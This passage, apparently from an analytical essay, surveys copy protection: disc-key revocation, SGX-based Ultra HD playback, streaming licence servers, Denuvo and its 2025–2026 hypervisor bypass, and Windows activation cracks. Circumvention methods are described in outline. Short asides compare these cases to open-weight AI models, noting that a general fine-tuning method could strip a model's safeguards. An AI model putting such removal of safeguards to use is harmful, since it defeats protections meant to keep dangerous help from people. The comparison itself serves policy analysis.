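### Films already in the shops

As with DVDs, revocation could not protect discs already sold or waiting in warehouses, so the published processing key still opened every film issued before 22 May 2007. Revocation had no effect on keys that each opened a single film, such as those muslix64's program used, because they were the last keys in the chain.

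Doherty defended the design by comparing it to a locked house whose owner has left the keys in the street. He said there was nothing wrong with the lock, and the owner could change it. He was right about the cipher, since nobody had found a flaw in AES that would decrypt the discs. But a film studio, unlike a homeowner, has to give a key to the same people it wants to stop from copying its films.

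Better safeguards in the next open-weight model would help less than a better lock on the next film, because a new film has its own audience whatever happens to old ones, while someone attempting a dangerous task may need only an older model.

Revocation also inconvenienced people who had paid. One Blu-ray buyer reported that a boxed set of the BBC's *Planet Earth* came with a slip of paper advising customers to update their players. The slip did not mention revocation.

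### Ultra HD discs and Intel's missing feature

Ultra HD Blu-ray, the 4K format that appeared in 2016, used a new version of AACS. Software players had been the usual source of leaked keys, so the new rules for PCs relied on trusted hardware, a part of a chip that runs code and holds keys out of reach of the device's owner. The hardware was Software Guard Extensions (SGX), a feature of Intel processors. SGX keeps a program's secrets in encrypted memory that even the operating system cannot read, which should defeat the method that worked on WinDVD. It also lets the processor prove to a remote server that it is running the approved program.

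CyberLink's PowerDVD became the first licensed PC player for these discs in 2017. Customers needed a recent Intel processor with SGX, a suitable drive and a monitor with the latest version of HDCP. AMD's processors had no SGX, so people who owned them could not play the discs with PowerDVD.

The new scheme didn't keep the films locked either, and by the end of 2017 people had posted keys for dozens of Ultra HD films. In *SGX.Fail* (2022), Stephan van Schaik and colleagues examined PowerDVD and concluded that Intel's slow and complicated security updates had forced its vendor to compromise, because a strict rule against outdated machines would have shut out paying customers.

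Intel then dropped SGX from its consumer processors, beginning with the 11th generation of its Core line in 2021, and kept it in server chips. Someone who bought a new PC could no longer use the licensed software to play Ultra HD discs they already owned. CyberLink advised customers who wanted to keep watching their discs to stay on older Intel machines. Standalone players and pirated copies still worked. Customers lost playback because a chip maker had withdrawn a feature that the film lock depended on, not because of an attack or a revocation.

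### Streaming: a licence for every viewing

Streaming removed the problem of a disc that carries its keys forever. Most large services use Google's Widevine, Microsoft's PlayReady or Apple's FairPlay, often all three, because different devices support different systems. When a subscriber presses play, a server decides whether to supply the key:

1. The player downloads the encrypted film.
2. It sends a request to a licence server, signed with a secret key that belongs to the device or the player program.
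3. The server checks the subscriber's account and looks for the device on a list of revoked ones.
4. If both checks succeed, the server sends the film's key, locked so that only that device can open it, with conditions such as an expiry time.
5. The player opens the key in a protected part of the program or chip and decrypts the film as it plays.

The protection in the last step varies. Widevine's level 3 (L3) uses only software, which scrambles its own code to hide the keys. At level 1 (L1), trusted hardware holds the keys and also handles the decrypted video. PlayReady's security levels SL2000 and SL3000 differ in a similar way. Services commonly limit software-only players to lower resolutions and reserve 4K for hardware-backed ones, so breaking the weaker level yields a less valuable copy.

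Researchers have repeatedly broken the software levels. In January 2019 David Buchanan announced that he had defeated Widevine L3 after a few evenings of work, by causing errors in its hidden AES calculation and working out the key from the faulty results. In 2024 Adam Gowdiak, a Polish researcher, reported extracting film keys from PlayReady's software on Windows and said the method worked on several major services. That year a Microsoft engineer also accidentally revealed secrets by uploading debugging data to a public forum. Corvaisier (2024) wrote in *PlayReady DRM Vulnerability* that the data exposed keys and unpublished details of Warbird, the system Microsoft uses to scramble the code.

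### The leaks and revocations of 2025 and 2026

In the summer of 2025, PlayReady certificates, which devices use to identify themselves to licence servers, leaked online, reportedly including some from the hardware-backed level. Microsoft demanded the removal of the leaked material and Amazon suspended customer accounts, according to TorrentFreak's *PlayReady DRM Leak Triggers Microsoft Takedown and Amazon Account Suspensions*. Red Hot Cyber reported the leak on 6 August in *PlayReady Certificate Leak Forces Microsoft to Step In to Protect Streaming* (2025).

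Microsoft released a new version of its licence-server software on 4 September and required its partners to install it within six months, according to the *PlayReady API* release notes of Axinom, which runs licence servers for video services. In February 2026 Axinom added messages to its PlayReady and Widevine services that notify a player when it is refused a licence because it has been revoked. Its *Widevine API* release notes distinguish temporary revocations from permanent ones. In April Microsoft released PlayReady 4.8, which has a new list of revoked device certificates.

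Servers are easier to update than devices. Fora Soft, a video-software company, points out that each Samsung television keeps the PlayReady software it shipped with, and that even the 2026 models list version 4.5. A server can refuse a television whose key has leaked, but it cannot give that television better protection.

Google replaces the Widevine software in desktop browsers more often. It releases a new version, waits for people to update, and then revokes all earlier ones. The dates below come from the notices in Axinom's *DRM Announcements*:

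| New version reaches Chrome users | Google revokes earlier versions | Days between |
|---|---|---|
| 25 October 2022 | 6 December 2022 | 42 |
| 14 August 2024 | 31 October 2024 | 78 |
| 4 February 2025 | 30 April 2025 | 85 |
| 28 October 2025 | 20 January 2026 | 84 |

The last two intervals are almost as long as the 90 days in the AACS licence, even though Chrome updates itself and Google can revoke a version from its own servers. Other browsers get the new software two or three weeks after Chrome, and some people are slow to update. Google revokes individual devices daily, and since 2023 it has dealt with whole series of devices once a month.

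A service can also ignore a revocation. The new version didn't support Windows 7 or 8, so in 2024 Axinom told services with viewers on those systems that they could override Google's decision if they accepted the risk of films being copied through the old version, which had a known weakness. In 2025 Google also took away paying customers' ability to save Widevine-protected video for offline viewing in desktop browsers, beginning with the September release of Chrome.

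### Why films still leak

Unprotected copies of major streaming releases often appear online within hours, although the services can change their keys whenever they like. Each viewing has its own licence, but the film's key is usually the same, because the service stores identical encrypted files on servers around the world and sends them to millions of people. Encrypting the film separately for every viewer would be expensive, and the service could no longer send everyone the same files. Anyone who extracts the key from one viewing can therefore decrypt the whole film and make a copy that needs no key, so changing the key later doesn't affect that copy.

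The licence server also cannot distinguish someone with a stolen device key and an ordinary subscription from any other customer. The service can revoke the device only after it learns which device's key leaked, perhaps because somebody published the key or because one device requested hundreds of films. Pirates therefore have the same reason as SlySoft to keep working keys private. If one key is revoked, they need only one more, and the services cannot revoke every weak device without turning away honest owners.

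Some copying doesn't require the film's key, because the picture must eventually reach a screen. HDCP encrypts the picture on the cable between the player and the display, but its value has been doubtful since its master key became public in 2010. Studios can still hide different marks in the pictures they send to different viewers and look for those marks in pirated copies. A service can then trace a leaked film to an account and close the account before the next release, though the subscriber may have opened it with a false name.

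## Denuvo: game protection that aims only to delay

Film studios wanted their copy protection to last as long as the discs stayed on sale, but PC game publishers have mostly settled for protecting the first weeks after release, when a game earns most of its money. Many of them buy Denuvo Anti-Tamper, which the Austrian company Denuvo introduced with *FIFA 15* in 2014, and hope that nobody will break it during those weeks. Denuvo's owner, the security company Irdeto, also sells it as protection for that early period. Irdeto once counted 355,000 illegal downloads of a major sports game in two weeks, 12% of them on the first day that a cracked copy was available. DSOGaming quoted Denuvo's managing director, Reinhard Blaukovitsch, warning of large losses if crackers succeed within 14 days of release. These figures come from the seller, and many of the people who downloaded the game would never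 have paid for it.

### Tokens, hidden checks and a new build for each game

Denuvo doesn't stop anyone from copying a game's files. It makes them useless without a licence token, a piece of data that works on only one computer. In outline:

1. When a player first starts the game, the program collects details of the computer's hardware and sends them to a server.
2. The server checks that the player has a licence and returns a token calculated from those details.
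3. While the game runs, it repeatedly checks the token against the hardware.
4. If the two don't match, the game stops working.

A copy of a friend's game, even with its token, therefore runs only on the friend's computer. A buyer who changes hardware may need a new token, and Denuvo limits the number of activations.

Older games often made one simple check, such as whether the original CD was in the drive. According to Tom's Hardware's *A brief history of Denuvo DRM and the new hypervisor bypass*, a person of middling skill could get past such a check in an afternoon. Denuvo scatters its checks through the program and obfuscates the code around them. One technique translates parts of the game into instructions for a processor that doesn't exist, which a small interpreter inside the game, called a virtual machine, then executes. Someone who steps through the game with a debugger sees the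 interpreter running, and has to work out what the invented instructions mean to understand the code. Removing the translated parts doesn't help, because the game needs some of them to run.

Nobody has proved that this kind of obfuscation is secure, but it only has to delay crackers until the main sales period is over.

Denuvo also builds the protection separately for each game. Someone who had cracked one game had better tools and a good idea of what to look for, but still had to repeat much of the work on the next. One published crack opened a game for everybody, so Denuvo was weak by Biddle and colleagues' standard. But the crack didn't open other games, which mattered most to a publisher with a new release.

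Tom's Hardware describes a contest in which the advantage changed hands several times:

| Period | How the protection held |
|---|---|
| 2014 | Crackers needed about a month |
| From 2016 | A new version held for about a year and a half |
| 2017 | Cracks on the day of release became normal again |
| 2018 | More obfuscation cost crackers weeks or months per game |
| 2019 | Crackers caught up |
| 2020 to late 2025 | Most games remained uncracked |
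| Early 2026 | Bypasses appeared within hours of release |

The long lull in cracks after 2020 probably came as much from a shortage of attackers as from better protection. Apparently only two people were working on current versions of Denuvo, first a cracker called Empress and then one called voices38. As in the first-break calculation, having few attackers can delay a break as much as strong protection can. Cracking Denuvo took rare skill and a great deal of unpaid time, which kept the number of attackers small, but Denuvo could not count on that continuing.

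### What a few weeks are worth

William Volckmann, a researcher at the University of North Carolina, tried to estimate the monetary value of the delay in a study in *Entertainment Computing*. According to KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release*, he examined 86 Denuvo-protected games released between September 2014 and the end of 2022 on Steam, the largest online shop for PC games. Because publishers rarely disclose sales, he estimated them from the number of new user reviews on Steam and, for single-player games, the average number of people playing.

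The main difficulty was separating the effect of a crack from other influences on sales. If crackers preferred hits, cracked games might outsell uncracked ones and piracy would look harmless. Volckmann therefore checked whether anything predicted a quick crack. According to TechSpot, price, genre and popularity did not, and he concluded that the timing was close to random among games that interested crackers.

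If the timing of cracks is random, comparing games cracked early with games cracked late can show how a crack affects sales. Suppose crackers broke one game in its second week and another in its twentieth. The second game's sales in the weeks between show roughly how the first would have sold without a crack. Over many games, accidental differences should average out.

Volckmann's main result was that a crack in the first week cost a game about 20% of its total revenue. WN Hub's *Cracking Denuvo protection in the release week results in a 20% drop* (2024) put the loss at 5% for a crack at six weeks and almost nothing at twelve. KitGuru added that a crack reduced revenue by about 19% in each week after it appeared. These figures are consistent if a crack takes about a fifth of the revenue a game has yet to earn. A 5% loss at six weeks would then mean that the game had already earned about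 three quarters of its revenue.

For a game that would earn $100 million without piracy, keeping crackers out for six weeks is worth about $15 million. Another six weeks adds at most $5 million, and protection after that adds almost nothing.

Press accounts differ on what a further figure, 15%, measures. heise online's *Games* describes it as the average loss in the first twelve weeks, with a median of 20%, while TechSpot describes it as the average share of revenue that Denuvo protected. The accounts broadly agree on the 20% loss from an early crack.

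That number is an estimate with a wide margin of error, partly because reviews are an imperfect stand-in for sales. People who buy a game at full price on the first day may be more likely to review it than those who buy it on sale two years later. If so, the method overstates the share of revenue earned in the early weeks, and protection after week twelve would be worth more than Volckmann found. Reviews also reflect how many people bought the game, not how much they paid.

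The early cracks were few, too. According to Mein-MMO's *20 Percent*, crackers broke a quarter of the protections within about seven weeks, half within five months and three quarters within just over a year. A quarter of 86 is about 21 games, and the estimate for the first week depends on the earliest of them. (If crackers had kept up a steady effort, they would have reached three quarters after ten months. The slower pace is what one would expect if they lost interest in older games, or if some games were simply harder.)

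The assumption of random timing is also hard to confirm, because Volckmann could test only the traits he could measure. A publisher that took special care in building Denuvo into its game may also have taken special care over the game itself, in which case some of the sales he credited to Denuvo would be due to the game's quality.

Finally, because all 86 games had Denuvo, the study can show what a publisher loses when the protection fails, but not how many people refused to buy a game because it had Denuvo. The results may not carry over to small studios either. Rami Ismail, an independent game developer, said in PC Gamer's *The state of PC piracy in 2016* that launch day matters most to the biggest publishers and that small teams cannot afford Denuvo. He told PC Gamer that DRM exists "to convince people to not wait for the crack, not to stop piracy".

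A short delay is valuable for a game because it protects early sales. An AI model that could help someone make a weapon, however, would be as dangerous in its second year as in its first month, unless other defences had improved by then.

### The bypass beneath Windows

In December 2025 a group called MKDev published a documented demonstration of a new way to run *Persona 5 Royal* without a licence. It used a hypervisor, a program that runs beneath the operating system and can intercept a game's instructions to the processor and return false results. According to TorrentFreak, MKDev's hypervisor did this to the instructions Denuvo uses to check the computer. The protection kept running but detected nothing wrong, much as older programs had accepted an imitation dongle.

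Other pirates soon adapted the method. In early 2026 they released pirated copies of *Resident Evil Requiem* within hours of its launch and of *Crimson Desert* on its release day. A group called DenuvOwO produced most of the bypasses that followed. In April pirates announced that no single-player game with Denuvo remained on their list of unbroken titles, according to Tom's Hardware's *Denuvo has been cracked in all single-player games it previously protected*. The pirates kept this list themselves and counted bypassed games as broken, along with cracked ones. Maruccia noted in *Denuvo may have reached the end* that a few virtual-reality games still lacked a proper pirate release.

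Denuvo could not stop the bypass by rebuilding its protection for each game. It could hide its checks in new places, but every version had to get its information about the computer from the same kind of processor. The bypass changed that information and left the checks alone, so it mattered little how well a game had hidden them. Crackers had previously needed to analyze each game separately. Now a few people had done the analysis once, and adapting the result to another game was comparatively easy.

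*Resident Evil Requiem Denuvo Protection Fully Cracked Weeks After Release* (Ganesan, 2026) reported that Voices38, who continued to make full cracks, claimed to need about two weeks to remove Denuvo from a game with specially written tools. At that rate, one person would need about 120 weeks to crack 60 games, while DenuvOwO bypassed the protection in more than 60 in under a year.

Developers of open-weight models could run into the same problem. Even if they designed different safeguards for each new model, a general fine-tuning method could remove them without any analysis of how each one works.

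The bypass made piracy easier for crackers but riskier for users. A full crack is difficult to make but runs like any other program. To use the early bypasses, people had to turn off several Windows defences against malware and install a hypervisor written by semi-anonymous programmers. This hypervisor had more control over the computer than Windows did. An administrator of Steam Underground, the forum where much of this work took place, warned that a serious flaw in the hypervisor could give an attacker complete and undetectable access. Tom's Hardware worried that few users would remember to turn the defences back on.

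FitGirl, who distributes pirated games in compressed form, at first refused to carry the bypasses. Later versions required fewer changes to Windows, and FitGirl began to offer them with a warning label. TorrentFreak reported at the end of March that nobody had yet linked a major security incident to the bypasses. For a while, the security risk discouraged cautious players from pirating games that Denuvo no longer protected, but this effect weakened as the bypasses improved.

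### New versions and online checks

Irdeto told TorrentFreak that it was preparing stronger versions for the affected games. It promised that they would not slow the games down and that Denuvo would not run below Windows. Kirigiri, one of the bypass's developers, had argued that an ordinary program could never properly detect something running below the operating system.

The publisher 2K reportedly added a compulsory online check every 14 days to *NBA 2K25*, *NBA 2K26* and *Marvel's Midnight Suns*, apparently to counter the bypass. Denuvo normally fetches a token from its server when the player first starts the game, and again if the computer changes. With the new check, the token expires after two weeks and the game won't start until it has fetched another. The bypass could falsify responses from the player's own processor but could not produce a valid reply from Denuvo's server. A full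 crack could still remove the check.

Like other software companies' licence servers, the check puts part of the protection on a machine that the attacker doesn't own. It also makes a single-player game depend on an internet connection and on Denuvo's servers. Techdirt's *With Denuvo Completely Defeated, 2K Turns To Annoying Online Check In Requirement* (2026) argued that DRM almost never brings in enough extra sales to justify annoying the people who paid. Volckmann's results are evidence against "almost never", at least for big games with Denuvo in their first weeks, but they don't support fortnightly checks on a game that has been out for years, such as *Midnight Suns*.

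In October 2026 an updated Denuvo in *Star Wars: Galactic Racer* resisted the usual bypass. Pirates had an improved one by the end of the month, and reports of a full crack followed in November, according to GSMinfo's *Microsoft готує новий захист Windows 11* (2026). A delay of a few weeks is roughly what Denuvo sells, though it would be a poor result for protection meant to keep people out permanently.

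Microsoft may make the bypass harder to use. On 17 November it announced Windows Baseline Protection, which combines eight existing security features into a single test. A program will be able to check whether all eight are on and not start if any are off. Microsoft plans a full release in 2027, and the team behind the Battle.net games service is already trying it out. Denuvo has not said that it will use the test. If it does, pirates will presumably try to falsify the result, as they did with the processor's responses, and games won't start for some honest players with unusual or badly configured PCs.

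### Denuvo against voices38

Denuvo had other problems in 2026 besides the hypervisor bypass. Voices38 cracked *Doom: The Dark Ages*, the first of 2025's Denuvo games to lose its protection completely, and then removed Denuvo from *Resident Evil Requiem* less than 40 days after its release. Over 5 and 6 September, pirates released six more cracks within 24 hours, all for older games. Notebookcheck reported that voices38 made five of them and a returning cracker called 0xZeOn made the sixth, for *Far Cry 5*.

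On 14 September Denuvo sued voices38 in a federal court in California over 26 games. Van der Sar explained in *Denuvo Sues Game Cracker 'voices38' for Bypassing its Anti-Tamper DRM* that Denuvo could sue without owning the copyright in any of them because the DMCA, whose ban on circumvention tools the film studios used against Corley, allows anyone harmed by a violation to sue. Denuvo argued that the cracks damaged its business of selling protection. It asked for damages and for an order against circumventing its product in any current or future game.

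Denuvo had brought legal action against a cracker before. PC Gamer's *Denuvo brings legal action against one of its biggest enemies* reported that the police confiscated the equipment of that cracker, known as Voksi. This time Denuvo didn't know whom it was suing. Its complaint listed a Discord user number, a Reddit account and seven Steam profiles that it connected with voices38.

Because so few people can do this work, suing one of them could have more effect than it had with DVDs, where programmers wrote hundreds of equivalents to DeCSS. The lawsuit seems to have reduced the number of attackers for a time, although it mainly affected people whom Denuvo hadn't sued. DenuvOwO disbanded in late September, and CrackWatch, an account that follows game piracy, blamed the lawsuit. *DenuvOwO Cracks gehören nun offenkundig der Geschichte an* (Sobiraj, 2026) quotes a forum user who believed that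 the group's releases contained the source code of the bypass, which would let others continue the work. The improved bypass for *Galactic Racer* a month later suggests that somebody did continue it.

Voices38 told followers that everything would continue as normal, then stopped publishing. By 8 October the silence had lasted more than a month, according to GSMinfo's *Куди зник voices38, найвідоміший зламувач Denuvo* (2026), though nobody had confirmed the reason. Around the beginning of November, voices38 released a crack of *Onimusha: Way of the Sword*. PlayGround.ru's *voices38 взломал защиту Denuvo в Onimusha* noted that the cracker had lost one Reddit account and opened another. Later that month voices38 cracked *Phantom Blade Zero*, which had been out for less than a month.

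The court allowed Denuvo to demand account records from Discord, Reddit and Valve, the company that runs Steam, on 16 October. IT之家's *Denuvo 追查破解者 voices38 身份未果* (2026) reported what came back:

- Discord had a record of a deleted account, with no email address, telephone number or IP address.
- Reddit provided nothing and objected on grounds of free speech and the privacy of communications.
- Valve handed over records for all seven Steam accounts. They had seven different email addresses, and their billing and login details pointed to countries including the United States, Brazil, Germany, India and Kazakhstan.

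Denuvo was most interested in a Steam account created on the same day as the Discord account and used mostly from Germany. On the day the court approved the demands, the Steam account's owner changed the player name to "[deleted]". Voices38 denied any connection with the seven accounts. In late November Denuvo asked the court for more time, until 15 March 2027. It now wants to question internet providers, a private file-sharing site and the services behind voices38's cryptocurrency donations. Sobiraj (2026) expected all of this to fail in *Denuvo versus voices38*.

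Van der Sar pointed out that Denuvo could benefit even if it never identifies voices38. If voices38 never appears in court, Denuvo could win by default, and a court order would make it easier to have accounts and download links removed. That would slow the spread of cracks without preventing them.

### Whether the delay is worth its price

Publishers have a reasonable case for Denuvo when the protection lasts. If Volckmann is even roughly right, six weeks without a crack can protect enough revenue to justify a lot of irritation. Publishers seem to believe this, since some have removed Denuvo from their games after the launch period, which would make little sense if they regarded it as permanent protection. Tom's Hardware also mentions reports that Denuvo's contracts include monthly charges or a fee per activation, which could be another motive for removing it.

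The case for Denuvo was much weaker in the spring of 2026, when bypasses came out within hours. Publishers who paid for it then got mainly the deterrent effect of a bypass that was risky to install. *Resident Evil Requiem* nevertheless sold five million copies in its first five days (Maruccia, 2026, *Denuvo removed from Resident Evil Requiem, improving performance over hypervisor-based crack*). This is weaker evidence against the value of protection than it looks, because Capcom, the game's publisher, makes only about half of its sales on PC, many pirates would have avoided the early bypass, and nobody knows how many copies the game would have sold without a bypass.

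Players' main complaint about Denuvo is performance. Every check uses some processor time, and Tom's Hardware says that obfuscation can undo weeks of tuning by the developers. Denuvo denies that its product slows games. The figures people quote rarely settle the question, because few compare the shop version with the same game without Denuvo. According to voices38, one tester found that the full crack of *Requiem* ran on average 11 frames per second faster than the hypervisor version, and a YouTube comparison put the gain at about 5%. But the hypervisor may itself slow the game. TechRadar's *No, cracked versions of Resident Evil Requiem aren't performing better* found that pirated copies ran no faster than the official one, but Denuvo was still running in those copies. Together, the comparisons suggest that Denuvo slows this game slightly, perhaps by around 5%, which would matter most on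 slow computers.

Other drawbacks are easier to establish. Buyers face activation limits and online checks, and if Denuvo ever closes its servers, games that still need them will stop working. A study at the Rotterdam School of Management, recorded in RSM's *Studie*, suggested that games with Denuvo get worse ratings than games without it. Some of those ratings may be protests against DRM itself, but a publisher loses sales from a bad rating whatever the reason for it.

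Most of these drawbacks affect players for as long as the protection remains, while the publisher gets nearly all of the benefit in the first three months. Removing Denuvo after twelve weeks would therefore suit both players and publishers, and Volckmann recommended something close to that. According to KitGuru, publishers that remove it mostly wait about a year.

Publishers have not given up Denuvo after the events of 2026. PlayGround.ru reported that Ubisoft is adding it to a new edition, due on 3 December, of the 2011 platform game *Rayman Origins*.

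## Windows activation: a software licence lock over two decades

Denuvo succeeds if it protects a game for a few weeks, but a Windows licence has to be enforced for as long as people use the computer. Microsoft has used online activation for this since it released Windows XP in 2001. People have used Windows without paying throughout that time, but Microsoft has still become one of the world's most valuable companies.

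Early software publishers used disc tricks and dongles to tie a program to an object that was hard to copy. Serial numbers were cheaper, because the publisher only had to print a different one for each box. The installer checked that the number fitted a hidden pattern, but it couldn't detect how many other people had used the same one, so a buyer could share it with any number of friends. Programmers who worked out the pattern also wrote programs that generated new numbers.

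### A dongle in court

Dongles resisted casual sharing better, since two people couldn't plug in the same one at once. MGE UPS Systems, a maker of backup power supplies, used them to protect the software that technicians needed to recalibrate some of its products. According to the US Fifth Circuit appeals court's ruling in *MGE UPS Systems Inc v. GE Consumer and Industrial Inc* (2010), each dongle had its own password, an expiry date and a maximum number of uses. The software would not fully start unless it detected a dongle on the technician's laptop.

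Years after MGE introduced this system, hackers published general instructions on the internet for defeating such keys. Somebody altered MGE's software so that it no longer needed the dongle, and the altered version had no expiry date or limit on uses. By June 2000, employees of PMI, a company that serviced many brands of power equipment, had obtained a copy from an unknown source. General Electric (GE) bought PMI in 2001, and MGE sued in 2004. MGE alleged 428 uses of the software, some of them after a court had ordered GE to stop, while GE admitted five.

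A jury awarded MGE $4.6 million, but the appeals court found that MGE hadn't proved its damages. MGE had shown PMI's total revenue, even though only about a tenth of PMI's work on this type of equipment involved MGE's machines. An earlier version of the ruling, summarised by the National Law Review, left in place an order against further use of the software.

The court also rejected MGE's claim under the DMCA. MGE had no evidence that anyone at GE or PMI had removed the dongle check, and the court held that the ban on circumvention doesn't cover people who only use a program after someone else has disabled its protection. Those users may still be infringing copyright. By the same reasoning, someone who downloads a model after a stranger has removed its safeguards would not have circumvented anything, even if the statute protected model weights.

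### What Windows checks

Activation fixed the main weakness of serial numbers by letting Microsoft count how many computers used each one. When a buyer installs Windows, the computer sends Microsoft the serial number, called a product key, and a code that summarises its hardware. If the key is genuine and isn't already in use on too many machines, Microsoft's server approves the installation for that hardware. A buyer who replaces major parts may have to activate again.

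Since Windows Vista, which reached consumers in January 2007, the Software Protection Platform has managed these approvals. It keeps its records on the user's computer, in two files that TechSpot calls the "physical store" and the "token store". A copy without an approval mostly keeps working, but Windows 11 displays a reminder and blocks some settings, such as the desktop background.

Microsoft could have made Windows activation much harder to cheat by having every computer check in with its servers regularly, as 2K now does with some of its games. But some of Microsoft's customers run computers that never go online, and others run thousands of computers and don't want each one to contact Microsoft.

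Microsoft let owners activate Windows by telephone on computers without an internet connection. Windows displayed a long number called an installation ID, the owner gave it to an automated line, and the line supplied a confirmation ID to type in. Microsoft replaced the telephone line with a website on 3 December 2025, partly to prevent fraud. The owner can visit the site on another device, so the computer can stay offline. Neowin's *Microsoft confirms it just killed a unique and useful way to activate* (2026) noted that the telephone had also been a legal way to activate old versions that Microsoft no longer supported.

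Large customers were even harder to fit into the scheme. Corporate copies of Windows XP needed no activation, and a product key for them leaked before XP went on sale. With Vista, Microsoft introduced the Key Management Service (KMS), which lets a company run its own activation server. Microsoft authenticates the server, which then approves the company's PCs. Microsoft's *How to create a Key Management Services (KMS) activation host* explains that PCs accept this approval only after at least 25 of them have contacted the server, which presumably discourages home users from setting one up. The approval normally lasts 180 days, so a laptop that leaves the company eventually loses it. Microsoft's *Plan for volume activation* lists alternatives, including keys that work on many machines and an arrangement for isolated, high-security networks.

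### The easier routes

A KMS server was identifiable only by its software configuration, which people can copy, according to Notebookcheck's *Windows 11*. Pirates wrote programs that imitate a KMS server, and some of these run on the same PC they activate. The 25-computer minimum doesn't prevent this, because the PC gets the count from the server.

The best-known free activation tools come from a group called Massgrave. In November 2024 the group said that the KMS method had worked for at least 17 years, according to gHacks' *Hackers claim to have cracked Microsoft's software licensing protection almost entirely*. If so, it had worked almost since Microsoft introduced KMS. The group also said that another method, which exploited the digital licences Microsoft ties to a computer's hardware, had worked since 2018.

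Microsoft did close one route around activation in November 2025. Neowin's *Microsoft axes popular free Windows 11/10 KMS activation hack* (2025) describes how this method had tricked a Windows upgrade tool into extending a 180-day activation to 19 January 2038, the last date that a common computer time format can represent. Red Hot Cyber reported that other methods still worked.

Most people needed no skill to use these methods. Athey and Stern (2013), in *The Nature and Incidence of Software Piracy*, studied Windows 7 with anonymised data that Microsoft collected from users' computers. They traced most piracy of the retail version to a small number of widely distributed hacks, which is what the darknet argument predicts. They also found no evidence that various countries' actions against particular file-sharing sites had reduced Windows piracy. Both economists were then consulting researchers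 for Microsoft Research, so they had unusually good data but also a connection to the company whose losses they were measuring.

### The attack of February 2025

In February 2025 Massgrave released TSforge, a tool that attacks the Software Protection Platform directly. According to TechSpot, it puts forged data into the two stores, and the platform then accepts a fake product key or confirmation ID as valid. Android Authority's *This open-source tool can activate practically every Windows and Office release* (2025) noted that earlier tools had exploited the activation methods that feed the platform rather than the platform itself. GBHackers' *TSforge New Tool Bypasses Windows Activation on All Versions* (2025) called TSforge the first successful direct attack.

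TSforge works on every edition of Windows since Windows 7, including the server versions, and on Office since 2013. It can also unlock the paid security updates that Microsoft offers for Windows 10, whose ordinary support ended in October 2025. Massgrave praised the activation platform as an advanced design and a great improvement on the one in Windows XP, but the platform still stored its records on the pirate's own computer.

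The platform lasted about 18 years before this attack, far longer than CSS or any version of Denuvo. That is weak evidence that it was secure, because for nearly all of that time pirates had easier ways to get Windows and so had little reason to attack the platform. A model's safeguard could survive for the same reason. If people can download a similar model without the safeguard, few will bother to remove it.

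Microsoft has done little to stop the tools from spreading. Massgrave publishes them on GitHub, which Microsoft owns, and Android Authority noted that Microsoft could take them down at any time. According to 2023 reports, some Microsoft support engineers had used the tools for customers whose legitimate activation had failed. Microsoft may expect that the tools would reappear elsewhere if it removed them, so its inaction does not prove that it has decided to tolerate piracy.

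Microsoft's latest improvement to activation applies to the Key Management Service (KMS) servers that companies use to activate Windows. On 22 July 2026 it acknowledged that attackers had exploited "fake or cloned KMS servers" and announced that KMS servers will have to prove their identity with a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip on the motherboard. The requirement will begin with the next long-term release of Windows Server, which has no announced date. TechSpot suggested that this might end piracy through fake KMS servers. Notebookcheck disagreed because the check runs on the server, and a home user's fake server doesn't include it. Notebookcheck is probably right unless Microsoft also makes PCs reject servers that lack the proof. Even that wouldn't stop TSforge, which doesn't depend on a server.

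### How Microsoft gets paid

Most people get Windows with a new PC, and the manufacturer has already paid Microsoft for the licence. An unauthorised activation tool therefore costs Microsoft money only when someone wants a more expensive edition or builds a computer from parts.

Companies usually buy licences under contracts that let Microsoft check how many copies they have installed. A company that has installed too many normally has to buy the missing licences. Microsoft has also moved many customers from one-time purchases of Office to Microsoft 365, a subscription that includes email and file storage on Microsoft's servers. A pirate can copy the programs but not those services. This change was well under way by 2018, when the research firm IDC estimated that the cloud delivered 22% of software functionality worldwide.

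Piracy can bring in customers. Bill Gates once argued that if people were going to pirate software, he would rather they pirated Microsoft's. The economist Joshua Gans offered one reason in Digitopoly's *Aaugh rather than Arragh* (2013). A small firm may use Windows without paying until it wins an export contract, when the cost of a licence becomes trivial compared with the income. Gans compared this to a loan that the firm repays only once it has income, with somebody other than Microsoft enforcing repayment. The argument works best for a product that businesses everywhere use, because people who learned on a free copy are likely to want the same program at work, and it would not help a small developer whose program nobody needs for a job.

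### How much software is unlicensed

The most recent widely cited estimate for the whole world is for 2017. It comes from BSA's *Software Management* (2018), a survey that the software industry's trade association conducted with IDC:

| Year | Unlicensed, worldwide | United States | China | Commercial value, worldwide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 42% | 19% | 77% | $63.5 billion |
| 2013 | 43% | 18% | 74% | $62.7 billion |
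| 2015 | 39% | 17% | 70% | $52.2 billion |
| 2017 | 37% | 15% | 66% | $46.3 billion |

The percentages are shares of the software installed on PCs during the year. IDC multiplied the number of PCs that received software by the average number of programs on each, which it took from a survey of more than 22,500 users in 32 countries. It then subtracted legally acquired software, including free and open-source programs, and counted the rest as unlicensed.

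Small errors in the survey can change the estimated rate a lot. Suppose people installed 100 programs, 63 of them legally, so that 37% were unlicensed. If the survey overstated the number of programs by 10%, IDC would count 47 unlicensed programs out of 110, or 43%. If it understated the number by 10%, IDC would count 27 out of 90, or 30%. Either result would be off by much more than the two-point fall between 2015 and 2017, though the trend could still be right if each survey had the same error. For most countries, IDC also had to estimate the number of programs per PC from similar countries that it had surveyed.

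The $46.3 billion is the commercial value of the unlicensed software. Lost sales were smaller, because many of its users, like many game pirates, would never have paid.

BSA has an interest in high figures because it represents software companies, and TorrentFreak notes that it also takes legal action and lobbies. Its report uses the figures to persuade companies and governments to manage their licences better, mainly by warning about malware. It found a strong correlation (0.78) between a country's share of unlicensed software and how often its computers encountered malware. Pirated programs sometimes carry malware, but countries with weak enforcement may also have older and worse maintained computers, so the correlation doesn't show how much of the malware comes from piracy.

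Revenera's *Software Piracy and License Compliance 2026 Outlook* surveyed 501 product leaders between April and June 2025, and 31% called piracy a major cause of lost revenue. Revenera has also estimated that unlicensed use represents an $18.7 billion opportunity in countries with strong intellectual-property laws. Revenera sells tools for finding unlicensed users, so it benefits when software companies believe they are losing money to piracy.

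### Organisations and anonymous users

Windows uses the same activation system in the United States and China, yet BSA estimated that 15% of all PC software in the first country and 66% in the second was unlicensed in 2017. Differences in activation technology can't explain much of that gap. For Windows 7, Athey and Stern found that a country's income had no significant effect on piracy once they allowed for the quality of its institutions and its broadband. A plausible explanation is that activation works mainly where courts, contracts and auditors support it.

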